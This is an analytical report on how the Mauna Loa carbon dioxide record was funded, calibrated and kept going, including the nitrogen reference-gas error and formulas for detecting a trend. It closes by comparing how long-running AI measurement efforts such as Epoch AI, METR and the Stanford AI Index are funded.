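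Money that Congress had approved also arrived late. In April 2026 a pause in federal grants led the Global Monitoring Laboratory to furlough some employees, who returned after the government released the funds on 16 April. Inside Climate News does not explain the pause, so it could have been an administrative delay. But Balanced Weather reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has said an appropriation is "a ceiling, it is not a floor". If the administration acts on that view, the laboratory may be unable to pay its staff even when Congress has approved the money.

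The status of the Hilo office, from which NOAA's staff support the observatory, is less clear. In March 2025 the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, listed the office's lease for cancellation. NOAA was still proposing to close the Hilo site that June, so it had evidently not closed by then. The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 review covers the staff losses but does not mention leases.

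### The Keeling Curve Foundation

Keeling has also tried to find support outside the government. He is president of the Keeling Curve Foundation (Monroe, 2025, *Opinion piece in The Economist on what is lost*). The foundation encourages philanthropists, companies and governments to invest in long environmental records. It covers the oceans and the land as well as the atmosphere, so a donation would not necessarily go to Mauna Loa.

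The amount the foundation has raised is unclear. The journalist Andrew Revkin, who has advised it informally, hosted a discussion with Keeling and two other scientists in May 2026. Revkin's *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World* gives no total for donations and describes the record's budget as declining. In 2013, when Keeling was considering whether to approach private foundations, he thought a donor would probably want to see stable government support before committing money.

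## What does a gap or a change of instrument cost a long record?

A few missing months do little harm to a long record if measurements resume on the same scale. An unnoticed shift in the scale is more dangerous, because it can look like a real change in the air. Losing the people and reference gases that tie old readings to new ones would do the most lasting damage, since such a shift might then be impossible to correct. Scripps has had both missing months and a serious error in its scale. It could correct the error because it still had its staff, reference gases and old readings.

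### The missing spring of 1964

*Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues, 1976) reports the data for 1964 to 1971. The staff cuts at the observatory had left steady readings for only 18 days in January 1964, none from February to May, and nine days in June. (The later Scripps table does have an average for May.) Keeling and his colleagues fitted a curve to the whole record, combining a smooth long-term rise with a seasonal cycle, and used it to estimate the missing months.

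Averaging only the eight months of 1964 with data would have made carbon dioxide seem to fall, from 315.83 ppm in 1963 to 315.65 ppm, on the scale then in use. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa is high in spring, so the four missing months all belonged to the upper part of the yearly cycle. With estimates for those months included, the 1964 average is 316.35 ppm, a rise of about 0.5 ppm from 1963.

The estimates were good because the seasonal cycle is very regular. The monthly averages scattered around the fitted curve with a standard deviation of 0.27 ppm. Even if all four estimates had been wrong by that much in the same direction, the average for 1964 would have been off by only 0.09 ppm, about a tenth of one year's rise. The effect on the long-term trend was even smaller, because the gap fell within a year of the middle of the 14-year record, and readings near the middle have little influence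 on the slope of a fitted line.

The gap did erase the record of spring 1964. The curve describes a typical spring, so nobody can now find out whether that year's climb towards the May peak was unusual.

The gap also made a later finding less certain. The rise in carbon dioxide slowed in the early 1960s and sped up after 1967. Because of the gap, Keeling and colleagues were "reluctant to rule out" that the instrument had caused part of the apparent slowdown. No second record in the northern hemisphere could settle the question. Swedish aircraft samples were consistent with a slowdown, but the flights were too irregular to show one. The South Pole record showed similar changes, which is good evidence that they were real. But that record was not fully independent, because it depended on the same reference gases and had lost its own analyzer just before the Mauna Loa gap.

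Later figures suggest that the suspicion was partly right but that the gap was not the cause. NOAA publishes annual averages that must rely on Scripps data before 1974. For 1959 to 1965 these averages agree with the 1976 paper to within about 0.2 ppm, but for 1966, 1967 and 1968 they are 0.45 to 0.48 ppm higher. A shift at the restart would have affected 1964 and 1965 as well. With the revised figures, the average rise between 1962 and 1967 is 0.75 ppm a year instead of 0.63. Sundquist and Keeling mention that Scripps re-examined its data selection and the drift of its reference gases in 1982, and either could explain the change.

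### How nitrogen misled the analyzers

A much larger error had been present since the first day. Scripps made its reference gases by mixing carbon dioxide with pure nitrogen instead of air, because oxygen might have caused the mixtures to deteriorate. The error arose as follows:

1. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light only in narrow bands of wavelength, called lines. Collisions with other molecules broaden these lines and so change the amount of light absorbed, on which the analyzer's reading depends.
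2. Oxygen and argon, which make up almost 22% of dry air, broaden the lines by a different amount than nitrogen does. A calibration report by Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1983) gives this as the cause of the error.
3. The analyzer therefore responded differently to 320 ppm of carbon dioxide in nitrogen and to 320 ppm in air. Staff used the nitrogen mixtures to convert its signal into a concentration, and at sea level the result for air was about 3.9 ppm too low.
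4. The effect is larger at low pressure. On Mauna Loa the pressure inside the analyzer was about three-quarters of the sea-level value. Laboratory tests indicated that this added another 0.44 ppm to the error, and direct tests on the mountain gave 0.37 ppm.

Comparing the bottles with one another could not reveal the fault, because they all contained nitrogen. In the early 1970s, according to Sundquist and Keeling, researchers compared several kinds of analyzer and found discrepancies that only differing sensitivity to oxygen could explain. When researchers ran three makes side by side on mixtures with varying amounts of oxygen, the readings diverged. The three analyzers also gave different concentrations for the same cylinder of compressed air.

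Scripps then measured the error in two ways. In one, the staff froze the carbon dioxide out of compressed air and various reference gases, measured it with the manometer, and compared the results with the analyzer's readings. In the other, they mixed known amounts of carbon dioxide with nitrogen, oxygen or argon and ran the mixtures through the analyzer. For a reading of 320 ppm, the two methods gave errors of 3.89 and 3.88 ppm.

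Takahashi, Weaver and Prince (1976), working outside Scripps, found an oxygen effect of about 1.7% in the same make of analyzer (*The effect of oxygen in the carrier gas for infrared gas analysis*). That is about 1.5 times the Scripps figure for oxygen alone. Their result supports the explanation, but it suggests that another laboratory could not have corrected the Mauna Loa data to within 0.1 ppm by testing its own analyzer.

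### Three to five years of false growth

Sundquist and Keeling report that the entire Scripps data set had to be raised by 2.5 to 4 ppm. The record was rising by about 0.8 ppm a year at the time, so the correction equalled three to five years of growth.

A constant error of that size does not affect a trend, because it cancels when one year is subtracted from another. Most earlier conclusions had relied on such differences, so they still held. But if Scripps had switched in the mid-1960s to reference gases made with air, without realizing that this mattered, the record would have jumped by several ppm. Scientists could have mistaken the jump for a sudden release of carbon dioxide.

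The revision changed the trend slightly, because Scripps also corrected for a slow drift in its reference gases. The annual averages in the 1976 paper rise by 0.81 ppm a year from 1959 to 1971 on the old scale and by 0.89 ppm a year on the new one. Most of the difference comes from the drift, which had lowered the measured rise by 0.060 ppm a year. Sundquist and Keeling mention a drift of 0.06 ppm over the period 1959 to 1974 but don't say that this is the yearly rate, which adds up to about 0.9 ppm over the whole period.

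### The chain of comparisons

Scripps could recalculate the old data because every reading led back, through several ranks of bottled gas, to the manometer. Keeling and colleagues describe the comparisons:

| What the staff compared | With what | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Outside air | Working reference gas at the observatory | 10 minutes of gas after every 20 minutes of air |
| Working gas | Longer-lasting gases at the observatory | 20 or 30 times while in use |
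| Working gas | Longer-lasting gases at Scripps | 30 times, some before and some after its use in the field |
| The observatory's longer-lasting gases | Longer-lasting gases at Scripps | At least 50 times before and 50 times after use in the field |
| Some of the longer-lasting gases at Scripps | Gases measured with the manometer | At least 150 times |

Repeating the comparisons reduced random error. A single comparison of two gases at Scripps had a standard deviation of about 0.5 ppm, more than half of a year's rise in carbon dioxide. If the errors were independent, averaging 30 comparisons would reduce this to 0.09 ppm, and averaging 150 to 0.04 ppm. Comparing each bottle before and after its time on the mountain also showed whether its contents had changed there.

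Repetition does nothing about an error that all the measurements share, and the nitrogen error persisted through thousands of comparisons. Keeling and colleagues conceded that "no procedure can prove the absence of undetected systematic errors". But once they knew about the fault, the same chain let them correct every reading back to the start without measuring any of that air again. A reading of 320 ppm from July 1960 shows how:

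- The correction for drift lowered it to 319.16 ppm.
- The correction for oxygen, argon and the low pressure on the mountain raised it to about 323.4 ppm.
- Converting it to the manometer scale of 1974 gave 323.12 ppm.

The same reading from July 1970 became 323.74 ppm, because by then less of the drift remained to be corrected.

The journal received the paper in February 1973, but it did not reach its final form until January 1976. Scripps carried out an exhaustive set of manometer measurements in 1974.

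Scripps then prepared new reference gases in air but kept the old ones in nitrogen so that it could continue comparing the two. A calibration in the summer of 1985 covered 23 primary gases, 11 in nitrogen and 12 in air, and repeated a similar exercise from 1983 (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 1986). The work mattered well beyond Hawaii because the WMO had adopted the Scripps primary gases in 1976 for a worldwide network (Scripps Institution of Oceanography, 1983). Stations with different makes of analyzer could otherwise have got readings several ppm apart for identical air.

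### How many years does a shift cost?

The cost of a shift depends partly on how soon the trend would otherwise have become clear. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived a formula for the number of years of monthly data needed to detect one:

*n* = [3.3 (σ/|ω|) √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

- *n* is the number of years.
- ω is the trend, the change per year. The bars mean that only its size counts, whether it is a rise or a fall.
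- σ is the noise, the standard deviation of the monthly values once the trend and the seasonal cycle have been removed. It must be in the same units as ω.
- φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. When φ is positive, a high month tends to follow another high month, and such runs are easy to mistake for a trend.

The 3.3 comes from the test for detecting a trend. Weatherhead and her co-authors count a trend as detected when the estimate is more than twice its own standard deviation, which corresponds to 95% confidence. To pass that test nine times out of ten, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times that standard deviation. The power of 2/3 arises because the uncertainty of the estimated trend is inversely proportional to *n* to the power 3/2, since a longer record has more readings and spreads them over a longer time.

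For example, with a trend of 0.02 units a year, noise of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.3, the noise is five times the yearly trend, and 3.3 × 5 = 16.5. The square root is 1.36, so the bracket comes to 22.5. Raising that to the power 2/3 gives 8.0 years. The paper's table gives 7.9 for the same values.

If someone replaces the instrument partway through and nobody knows how much higher or lower the new one reads, an analyst has to estimate the shift from the same data as the trend, which takes longer. The required time increases by a factor of 1/[1 − 3τ(1 − τ)]^(1/3), where τ is the fraction of the record that came before the change. The worst case is a change halfway through, when the factor is 1.59 and the 8 years become nearly 13. Somebody then has to fund almost five extra years of measurements. If the change comes a quarter of the way through, the factor is 1.32 and the total is about 10.5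 years.

Ignoring the shift is worse, because it makes the estimated trend wrong rather than just delaying it. If the noise in successive months is uncorrelated, a shift halfway through the record adds 1.5 times its size, divided by the record's length in years, to the estimated trend. A jump of 3 ppm in the middle of a 14-year carbon dioxide record would add 0.32 ppm a year, which is more than a third of the actual rate of rise in the 1960s.

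Weatherhead and colleagues found a real example in measurements of ultraviolet radiation at Albuquerque, New Mexico. A simple analysis showed a fall of 0.85% a year. When they allowed for a sudden drop in September 1986, they estimated a rise of 0.10% a year instead, with three times the uncertainty. They did not know whether the instrument or the environment had caused the drop.

Running the old and new instruments together for a while avoids most of this added uncertainty. In one of the cases studied, a shift of unknown size in the middle of a ten-year record made the trend 1.8 times as uncertain as it would have been without a shift. Good information from an overlap reduced that to 1.2 times. Scripps followed the same principle when it kept the nitrogen mixtures alongside the new ones.

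### Why carbon dioxide is an easy case

The formula applies when the trend is a straight line, each month's noise depends on the month before and otherwise varies at random, and there is a single permanent shift on a known date. It does not cover a slow drift like the one in the Scripps reference gases, because a steady drift looks exactly like a trend, and more data from the same instrument cannot separate them.

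Users of the formula also have to know the noise and its correlation in advance. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years, but if the correlation were estimated from only two years of data, the plausible range would be 9 to 20 years.

These uncertainties hardly matter for carbon dioxide, because the trend is large compared with the noise. Between 1959 and 1971 the concentration at Mauna Loa rose by 0.89 ppm a year, while the monthly averages scattered by 0.27 ppm around the fitted curve. Even with an assumed correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1.4 years to detect the trend, or 2.3 years with an unknown shift in the middle. The approximation is crude for such short records, but the result is consistent with Charles Keeling's 1960 report of a rise, which used about two years of data.

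A gap or change of instrument can do much more harm to other records from the same mountain. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting the trend they expected in ultraviolet radiation at Mauna Loa from the loss of ozone would take 97 years, because the trend was only 0.6% a decade and the monthly noise was 12%. For ozone near the ground there, detecting a change of 5% a decade would take about 42 years. One unexplained change of instrument in records like these could delay detection by decades.

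### Losing the bottles and the people

Morgan and Keeling write that hundreds of groups can measure carbon dioxide with commercial analyzers, but only Scripps and later NOAA have played the central part in supplying the reference gases. If both programs closed, the world would lose its common scale and the people who know how it was built.

Another laboratory could eventually build a manometer and make good measurements. The Scripps and NOAA scales have differed by a few tenths of a ppm at most, so a competent new laboratory might get about as close. That would be enough to show that carbon dioxide was still rising, but not to preserve the fine comparisons between stations.

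The older readings would be harder to rescue. The Scripps CO2 Program's data page, *Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*, warns that they are still subject to revision when the standard gases are recalibrated. Somebody has to be able to make those revisions, including to readings taken more than 60 years ago.

Suppose the Scripps program had ended in 1971, before anyone had corrected the nitrogen error, and another laboratory had begun measuring at Mauna Loa four years later with reference gases made in air. Its first readings would have been several ppm higher than the last ones from Scripps, partly because carbon dioxide had risen and partly because the scale had changed. The new staff could have tested an analyzer of the same make, as Takahashi and colleagues did, to estimate how much of the difference came from oxygen. But they would have needed the original bottles to correct for the drift,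 and a closed laboratory might not have kept them.

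## What kept the record going when others ended?

The Mauna Loa record survived mainly because its leaders could replace one sponsor with another, and someone at Scripps was always trying to do so. The record also depended on an observatory that other people kept open and staffed. Discoveries helped less than the program's own scientists suggest, since officials also withdrew support in productive years. Luck probably mattered more than it appears to, because most of the evidence comes from a single series that survived.

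### How many sponsors paid at once?

Sundquist and Keeling charted the program's yearly funding by source from 1956 to 2005, in 2007 dollars. Their chart lists ten sponsors: the Weather Bureau, the International Geophysical Year, NSF, NOAA with its immediate predecessor, DOE, NASA, the National Bureau of Standards, the California Space Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute and a joint United Nations source. Morgan and Keeling extended the chart in 2025, adding the oil company BP and Schmidt Sciences, the Schmidts' philanthropic organization.

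Having ten sponsors made the record less secure than the number suggests. The Weather Bureau later became part of NOAA, and seven of the ten spent US federal money, so Congress could cut most of them in the same year. The chart leaves out the Weather Bureau's staff at Scripps and what agencies spent directly on running remote stations, so it understates the role of the bureau, whose withdrawal stopped the record in 1964.

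The program seldom had many of these sponsors at the same time. The dated accounts of its funding suggest this pattern:

| Period | Who paid cash for the measurements | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1958 | Weather Bureau and the geophysical year | Two, closely linked |
| 1964–1971 | NSF | Apparently one |
| Late 1970s | NSF, DOE and other agencies | Several, all reluctant |
| Start of 1981 | Nobody with a firm commitment | None |
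| 1982 | DOE, the power industry's institute, NSF at times | Two or three |
| 2010–2013 | DOE | Apparently one |
| 2015 | DOE, NSF and the Schmidts | Three |

The entry for 1964 to 1971 is based on the acknowledgments in the group's 1976 paper, which list only NSF as a source of grants. NSF's six grants would cover 12 to 18 years if each lasted two or three years.

Having several funders at once does not appear to have been the program's main protection. The analyzer kept running through the late 1960s with NSF as its only funder. Scripps Institution of Oceanography dates the most serious threat to the early 1980s, when NSF, NOAA and DOE were working together to put all carbon dioxide measurements under NOAA. Because the three agencies shared a plan, they gave the program little more protection than a single funder would have.

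Having another sponsor to apply to after a refusal was more useful. Suppose a series depends on three-year grants, so it needs about 16 renewals in the 47 years from 1958 to 2005. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the chance of winning all 16 is 0.9¹⁶, or 19%. If another sponsor would step in after four out of five refusals, the risk of losing all support at any one renewal falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of lasting 47 years rises to 0.98¹⁶, or 72%.

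These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that each sponsor's decision is independent of the others. That was untrue in 1981, when the Reagan administration was cutting environmental research at every agency. A sponsor outside the federal government would have protected the record better that year than another federal agency.

### Was it one man's persistence?

Charles Keeling's persistence was not enough to explain why the Mauna Loa record survived, although AIP's history calls the energy of scientists "the most crucial support" for the work. He fought for the record, but his other series did not survive. After the cuts of 1963 and 1964, he got the Mauna Loa analyzer running again, but not the one at the South Pole.

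After Charles Keeling died in 2005, his son Ralph took over the record and raised money in much the same way. The record therefore seems to have depended less on Charles himself than on someone always treating it as his own responsibility, and few laboratories can count on a founder's child to do that.

The surviving documents probably exaggerate the importance of persistence. The funding chart and AIP's history both rely heavily on Charles Keeling's files. A scientist who fights for his funding leaves proposals and angry letters, while an official who quietly keeps a small item in a budget may leave no record. Without the interview with Donald Pack, for example, the Weather Bureau's unofficial help to Keeling might have gone unrecorded.

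### Did discoveries win over the reviewers?

Sundquist and Keeling write that the measurements "were sustained above all by a multidecade research quest" to understand the carbon cycle. They add that each successful proposal showed that other scientists approved of the monitoring and calibration as well as the research.

A flow of findings does not seem to have been the record's main protection, because support weakened even while findings were still coming. Keeling and Bert Bolin published their analysis of how carbon dioxide varies with latitude in 1963, the same year the Weather Bureau cut its staff. By 1981 the group had linked the yearly rise to El Niño, yet NSF decided to stop paying for the measurements. In 1995 Keeling's group reported an unexpectedly large uptake of carbon dioxide in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, and that same year his laboratory lost the job of supplying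 the world's reference gases, though there were good reasons for that decision.

Reviewers could still end the program, and its findings gave them reason to support it. But most threats came from budget cuts and NSF's view that monitoring was not research, and good reviews could do little about either.

The record's first discovery, the rise in carbon dioxide that Keeling reported in 1960, may have protected it more than all the later ones. Publicity helped save the monitoring in 1981, and the public already knew about the rise. A graph that keeps confirming an old result can be easier to defend in a newspaper than a new finding about El Niño, even though a research agency would rather pay for the new finding.

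### The salary and the mountain

A university gives a scientist a salary and an office between grants. AIP's history points out that Keeling's group also drew on money from the State of California, private fund-raising and endowments, sources that acknowledgments in scientific papers usually omit. That support let him spend months looking for a sponsor without losing his own job, but it could not replace a technician in Hawaii.

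Keeling's university post better explains how the record survived the later crises than how it survived the early ones. He joined the Scripps faculty in 1966 and became a professor in 1968, according to the guide to his papers at the UC San Diego Library. Even if he held a more junior post before then, he didn't have a professor's security during the crises of 1958 and 1964.

Interruptions in the record are most clearly connected to losses of in-kind support. Measurements stopped in 1964, when the observatory lost staff, and again in 2022, when lava cut its power line. Shortages of cash alone led to smaller budgets and lost jobs at Scripps, but not to another gap of several months at Mauna Loa. In-kind support was therefore necessary, at least at this site, but it was not dependable because the agency that provided it could also withdraw it.

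### A plankton survey that lost its sponsor

The Continuous Plankton Recorder survey, which has lasted even longer than the Mauna Loa record, is a useful comparison. The British biologist Alister Hardy conceived it in the 1920s to map the small drifting organisms near the sea surface and relate them to fisheries and climate. Ships tow his sampling machine on their ordinary routes. Reid, Colebrook and colleagues date the early North Sea survey to 1931–1939 in *The Continuous Plankton Recorder*. The survey reopened in 1946 after the war and expanded across the North Atlantic from 1959.

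In 1988 the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) decided to close the Continuous Plankton Recorder survey. Supporters in several countries rescued it by sharing the cost and setting up a new body in 1990 to run it, the Sir Alister Hardy Foundation for Ocean Science (SAHFOS). NERC rejoined them in 1999.

The survey's publications had not protected its funding. Reid and colleagues write that money became harder to find in the decade before 1988, although some of the papers the survey produced then are now classics of plankton research. Like Keeling's group, the survey was doing good science for a sponsor whose priorities had changed.

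In-kind support did not prevent the decision either. *Climate change and the Continuous Plankton Recorder survey* (Reid, 2001) reports that more than 200 vessels had taken part and that their crews did all the work on board. Shipping companies and port workers helped without charge. This must have made the survey cheaper to rescue, but somebody still had to pay the people on land who ran it and analyzed the samples.

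After the rescue, the survey had a broader group of sponsors than when NERC could decide to close it. In its report for 2010, SAHFOS thanked NERC, the UK environment ministry, the British Antarctic Survey, the European Union and five other countries, including Canada and the United States. A budget cut in one country could no longer remove all the survey's funding. According to the CPR Survey, it still runs, now under the Marine Biological Association.

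The North Sea survey was rescued 57 years after it began, so its founder's persistence can't explain the rescue. Determined people must have organized it, but they were a group with backing in several countries. Keeling also had some support from abroad, but he mostly moved from one American agency to another for funding.

### Series that stopped

Point Barrow, on the Arctic coast of Alaska, had a carbon dioxide series similar in several ways to Mauna Loa's. John Kelley, a University of Washington researcher, went there in 1959 to build a weather research station. Keeling, who wanted Arctic data, helped him, and Kelley oversaw the construction of an analyzer at Scripps. *An Analysis of Carbon Dioxide in the Arctic Atmosphere near Barrow, Alaska* (1969) tabulates daily averages beginning on 10 July 1961. The measurements ended in 1967.

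The Navy funded the carbon dioxide measurements at Point Barrow. *An Analysis of Carbon Dioxide in the Arctic Atmosphere at Point Barrow* (Kelley, 1964) identifies one contract with the Office of Naval Research. In an interview for the University of Alaska Fairbanks (2015), Kelley recalled that the team had not worried about funding, and he said one official, Max Britton, was responsible for it. When a storm swept part of the station into the sea, the Navy paid for new equipment.

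Kelley does not explain why the Barrow series stopped, so it cannot be proved that relying on one sponsor ended it. But good instruments, Keeling's advice and a generous sponsor were not enough to keep it going for decades. Kelley described the project as a job. He joined the University of Alaska in 1969 and completed his doctorate in 1973, so while the series was running he lacked the kind of permanent post from which Keeling later defended his own. NOAA eventually chose Barrow for its own monitoring, but the measurements missed in between could not be recovered. The early readings are still available on the Scripps CO2 Program's *Point Barrow, Alaska* page.

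Nisbet wrote in 2007 that budget cuts had badly damaged Australia's monitoring program a few years earlier. The program had supported measurements in Scotland and at Cape Rama, on the Indian coast, where a series tracked carbon-13 in the monsoon winds. The Scottish series continued with German help, but the Cape Rama series found no new sponsor and ended. Scotland may have been easier for a European partner to reach, so the Scottish series' survival doesn't necessarily mean it had more scientific value.

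Nisbet also describes a case where having several possible sponsors did not help. The European Union closed its methane-monitoring network and left the work to individual countries, although methane crosses their borders. When many governments could pay, each has some reason to wait for the others. The plankton survey avoided this because its sponsors shared the cost through a foundation.

### Halley and the ozone hole

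The British Antarctic Survey's ozone measurements at Halley, on the Antarctic coast, lasted under very different arrangements. The survey, a public research body, ran both the station and the measurements, so the series did not need a university post or frequent changes of sponsor. The measurements also continued for nearly 30 years before they led to a major discovery in 1985, which shows that a record can last without a steady supply of famous results.

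A single organization with a lasting reason to be in Antarctica can therefore support a long series, but the measurements depend on its budget and its interest in them. The Weather Bureau dropped its carbon dioxide measurements even though it had a lasting reason to forecast the weather.

The fame of the ozone discovery did little to protect other records. NERC, the British Antarctic Survey's parent body, decided to close the plankton survey only three years after the ozone paper appeared. Officials could believe one long series had been worthwhile without expecting the same of another.

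### How much was luck?

The program benefited from lucky timing. Keeling wanted an expensive analyzer just as governments were paying for the International Geophysical Year, and he applied to NSF just after Sputnik had made Congress more willing to fund science. The director of Scripps appealed to Edward Frieman at DOE at the start of 1981, shortly before the new administration forced Frieman out. A few months later, the director would have been appealing to officials who planned to end the monitoring.

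The program had bad luck as well. Harry Wexler, Keeling's defender at the Weather Bureau, died the year before its cuts, and Frieman's decision came under attack almost immediately. Most of the rescues followed the same course, in which someone at Scripps appealed to a sponsor outside the budget that had failed. This shared pattern suggests that luck was not the main cause, though persistence gave the program more chances to be lucky.

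But we can't tell from the history of a survivor how often that approach fails. In the earlier calculation with one sponsor, 19 out of 100 identical series would last 47 years by chance alone. Each of the 19 would probably have a determined leader, a few good discoveries and a narrow escape. A historian who studied only those 19 might conclude that these things kept them going, even though the other 81 could have had them too.

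The known failures are a biased sample. Barrow left technical reports and had a link to Keeling, and a scientist lamented the end of Cape Rama in *Nature*. Series that stopped after two or three years, before they had produced much, would be harder to find. The evidence supports the value of a replacement sponsor fairly well, but there are too few cases to estimate how much each additional sponsor improves a record's chance of continuing.

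### Would NOAA's series have been enough?

If Scripps had stopped in May 1976, NOAA would have had two years of its own measurements at Mauna Loa. The best argument that little would have been lost is that scientists could have used those two years to estimate the offset between the two series and join them. Komhyr and colleagues later found that the monthly differences between the two series scattered by 0.18 ppm. If each month's difference were independent, 24 months would fix the offset to within about 0.04 ppm. Even if errors lasted a year at a time, leaving only two independent values, the uncertainty would be about 0.13 ppm, far less than one year's rise.

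NOAA kept measuring through the lean years of the 1980s. Its monthly averages stayed very close to Scripps's, and its network grew to more than 50 stations, compared with about a dozen for Scripps. Anyone who wanted to know whether carbon dioxide was rising, or how its seasonal cycle was changing, could have used NOAA's data. The money saved at Scripps might have paid for measurements somewhere new.

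Nisbet argues that a longer record made it easier to interpret events such as the fluctuations in carbon dioxide uptake after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. Without Keeling's early data, scientists would have had about 15 years of context instead of 30. This is a strong argument for having started in 1958 but a weaker one for continuing the Scripps measurements after 1976, because NOAA's series joined to the older readings would have been just as long.

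The best argument against stopping is that NOAA still relied on Scripps for calibration. NOAA's gases depended on primary standards at Scripps until 1995, so if the Scripps laboratory had closed completely, NOAA would have needed its own absolute method almost 20 years earlier. Without one, a slow drift in the bottled gases could have entered the record unnoticed. Repeated measurements with the manometer had revealed a slight drift in the Scripps reference gases too.

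A small drift would have biased estimates of how much carbon the oceans and plants were absorbing. It would not have hidden the increase in carbon dioxide, and it would have cancelled out of comparisons between stations that used the same gases. NOAA might have built a manometer sooner if it had had no choice, or the National Bureau of Standards might have taken on the job, as Lester Machta had suggested in 1965. In either case, a new group would have had to learn the work while other laboratories were already relying on it.

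Closing Scripps would also have made the 1976 changeover easier to attack. Scripps points out that someone looking at a sparse record could reasonably ask whether the points before and after 1980 were consistent. A change of laboratory raises the same doubt, and two years of overlapping measurements would have answered it well only while someone could still check the older data. In 1973, nothing could have answered it, because the correction for nitrogen was incomplete and NOAA had not begun measuring.

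Satellites at first missed the ozone hole, which shows that a newer and larger system can fail to replace an older one. The comparison is only partly fair to NOAA, which used the same kind of analyzer as Keeling and followed much of his procedure. Its Mauna Loa readings could probably have replaced his from 1976 without much harm, as long as the calibration laboratory in La Jolla stayed open.

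## Who pays for long-running measurements of AI, and how steady is the money?

Donors pay for most independent measurements of AI trends, meaning series that track what AI systems can do, or what goes into them, using methods meant to stay comparable over years. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, supplied about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount, and it supports at least two other organizations that measure AI. Money was plentiful in late 2026, but most of it had arrived in the previous two years, so these arrangements have not yet been through a funding shortage. AI companies contribute fees, free computing and access to their models, which may limit how freely the recipients can judge them.

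### Epoch AI and its main donor

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group founded in April 2022, collects data on the computing power, cost and hardware behind AI systems. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that readers can compare models that have no test in common.

The group started with one sponsor. According to Epoch's impact report for 2022, it had 13 staff, equal to nine full-time jobs, and a grant of $1.96 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Support us*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows how the foundation's general support has grown:

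| Date of award | Sum | Months since the previous award |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1.96 million | – |
| February 2023 | $0.19 million | 8 |
| April 2023 | $6.92 million | 2 |
| April 2024 | $4.13 million | 12 |
| April 2025 | $8.50 million | 12 |
| October 2026 | $22.73 million | 18 |

The foundation also gave $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers, $600,000 for computing, and $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. In total, the foundation gave $47.8 million of the $50.1 million, and the rest came from individuals and smaller funds. Schmidt Sciences, which has also supported the Mauna Loa record, paid for a pilot project, but the list doesn't include the amount.

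Epoch's list does not give the period each grant covers. If the April 2025 grant had to last until October 2026, it provided about $470,000 a month. The other listed donors have given about $2.2 million in total since 2022, which would have lasted less than five months at that rate. Epoch also earns money from paid research, so it would not necessarily close if the foundation stopped funding it, but it would probably have to shrink a great deal.

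The "general support" term in these grants is valuable because it lets Epoch spend the money on checking old entries and updating a database without presenting the work as new research. Charles Keeling never persuaded NSF to accept that kind of spending for long.

Epoch invests part of its savings in semiconductor and AI companies. It argues that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise and give it more money when its work matters most. But in a slump, the investments would lose value when donors might also be losing interest.

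### METR

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022. Its best-known series is the time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The series is young, but METR keeps adding to it, most recently on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

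METR received its first large sum five months before it published the time horizon. The Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists that works through the conference organization TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The announcement described a program to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and help companies and governments run them, but did not mention a long-running series of measurements. As with Keeling's smog money in 1954, the sponsors funded broader work that led to a trend measurement.

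METR's main shortage has changed since then. In 2025 Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree, because METR had to compete with rapidly rising pay at AI companies. By September 2026 she was saying the problem was talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It then secured commitments of around $71 million over six months.

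If all 35 people at METR earned the top advertised salary, the payroll would be $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million committed would cover it for four years. Most of them presumably earn less, but METR also has other costs, wants to grow, and may not yet have received all the money. Four years is still longer than Charles Keeling's usual NSF grants.

METR names more than a dozen sources of donations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is not among them. This range suggests that METR could survive the loss of any one donor, but the list doesn't give amounts, so one or two donors may provide most of the money. METR also keeps some funding information confidential, under a system of six levels of secrecy that covers unreleased models and relations with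 AI companies as well (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

### An index, a survey and a panel

Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report, published since 2017, on AI research, the performance of AI systems, the economy, policy and public opinion. It is an independent initiative within the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* describes a steering committee with members from universities and industry.

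The AI Index's supporters in 2026 were Google, OpenAI, NSF, Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the technology firm Infosys, according to Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a set of notes by outsiders. The notes don't give the amounts or terms of the funding. This group of companies, a foundation and a government agency is the most varied behind any of these series. The Index kept publishing when its editor-in-chief changed, and the previous editor still contributes.

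However, the Index gets much of its data from other organizations, including Epoch AI. Even if the Index's own budget were secure, the report could lose a data series if Epoch stopped updating it. The Index therefore depends more on Coefficient Giving's funding than its list of sponsors suggests.

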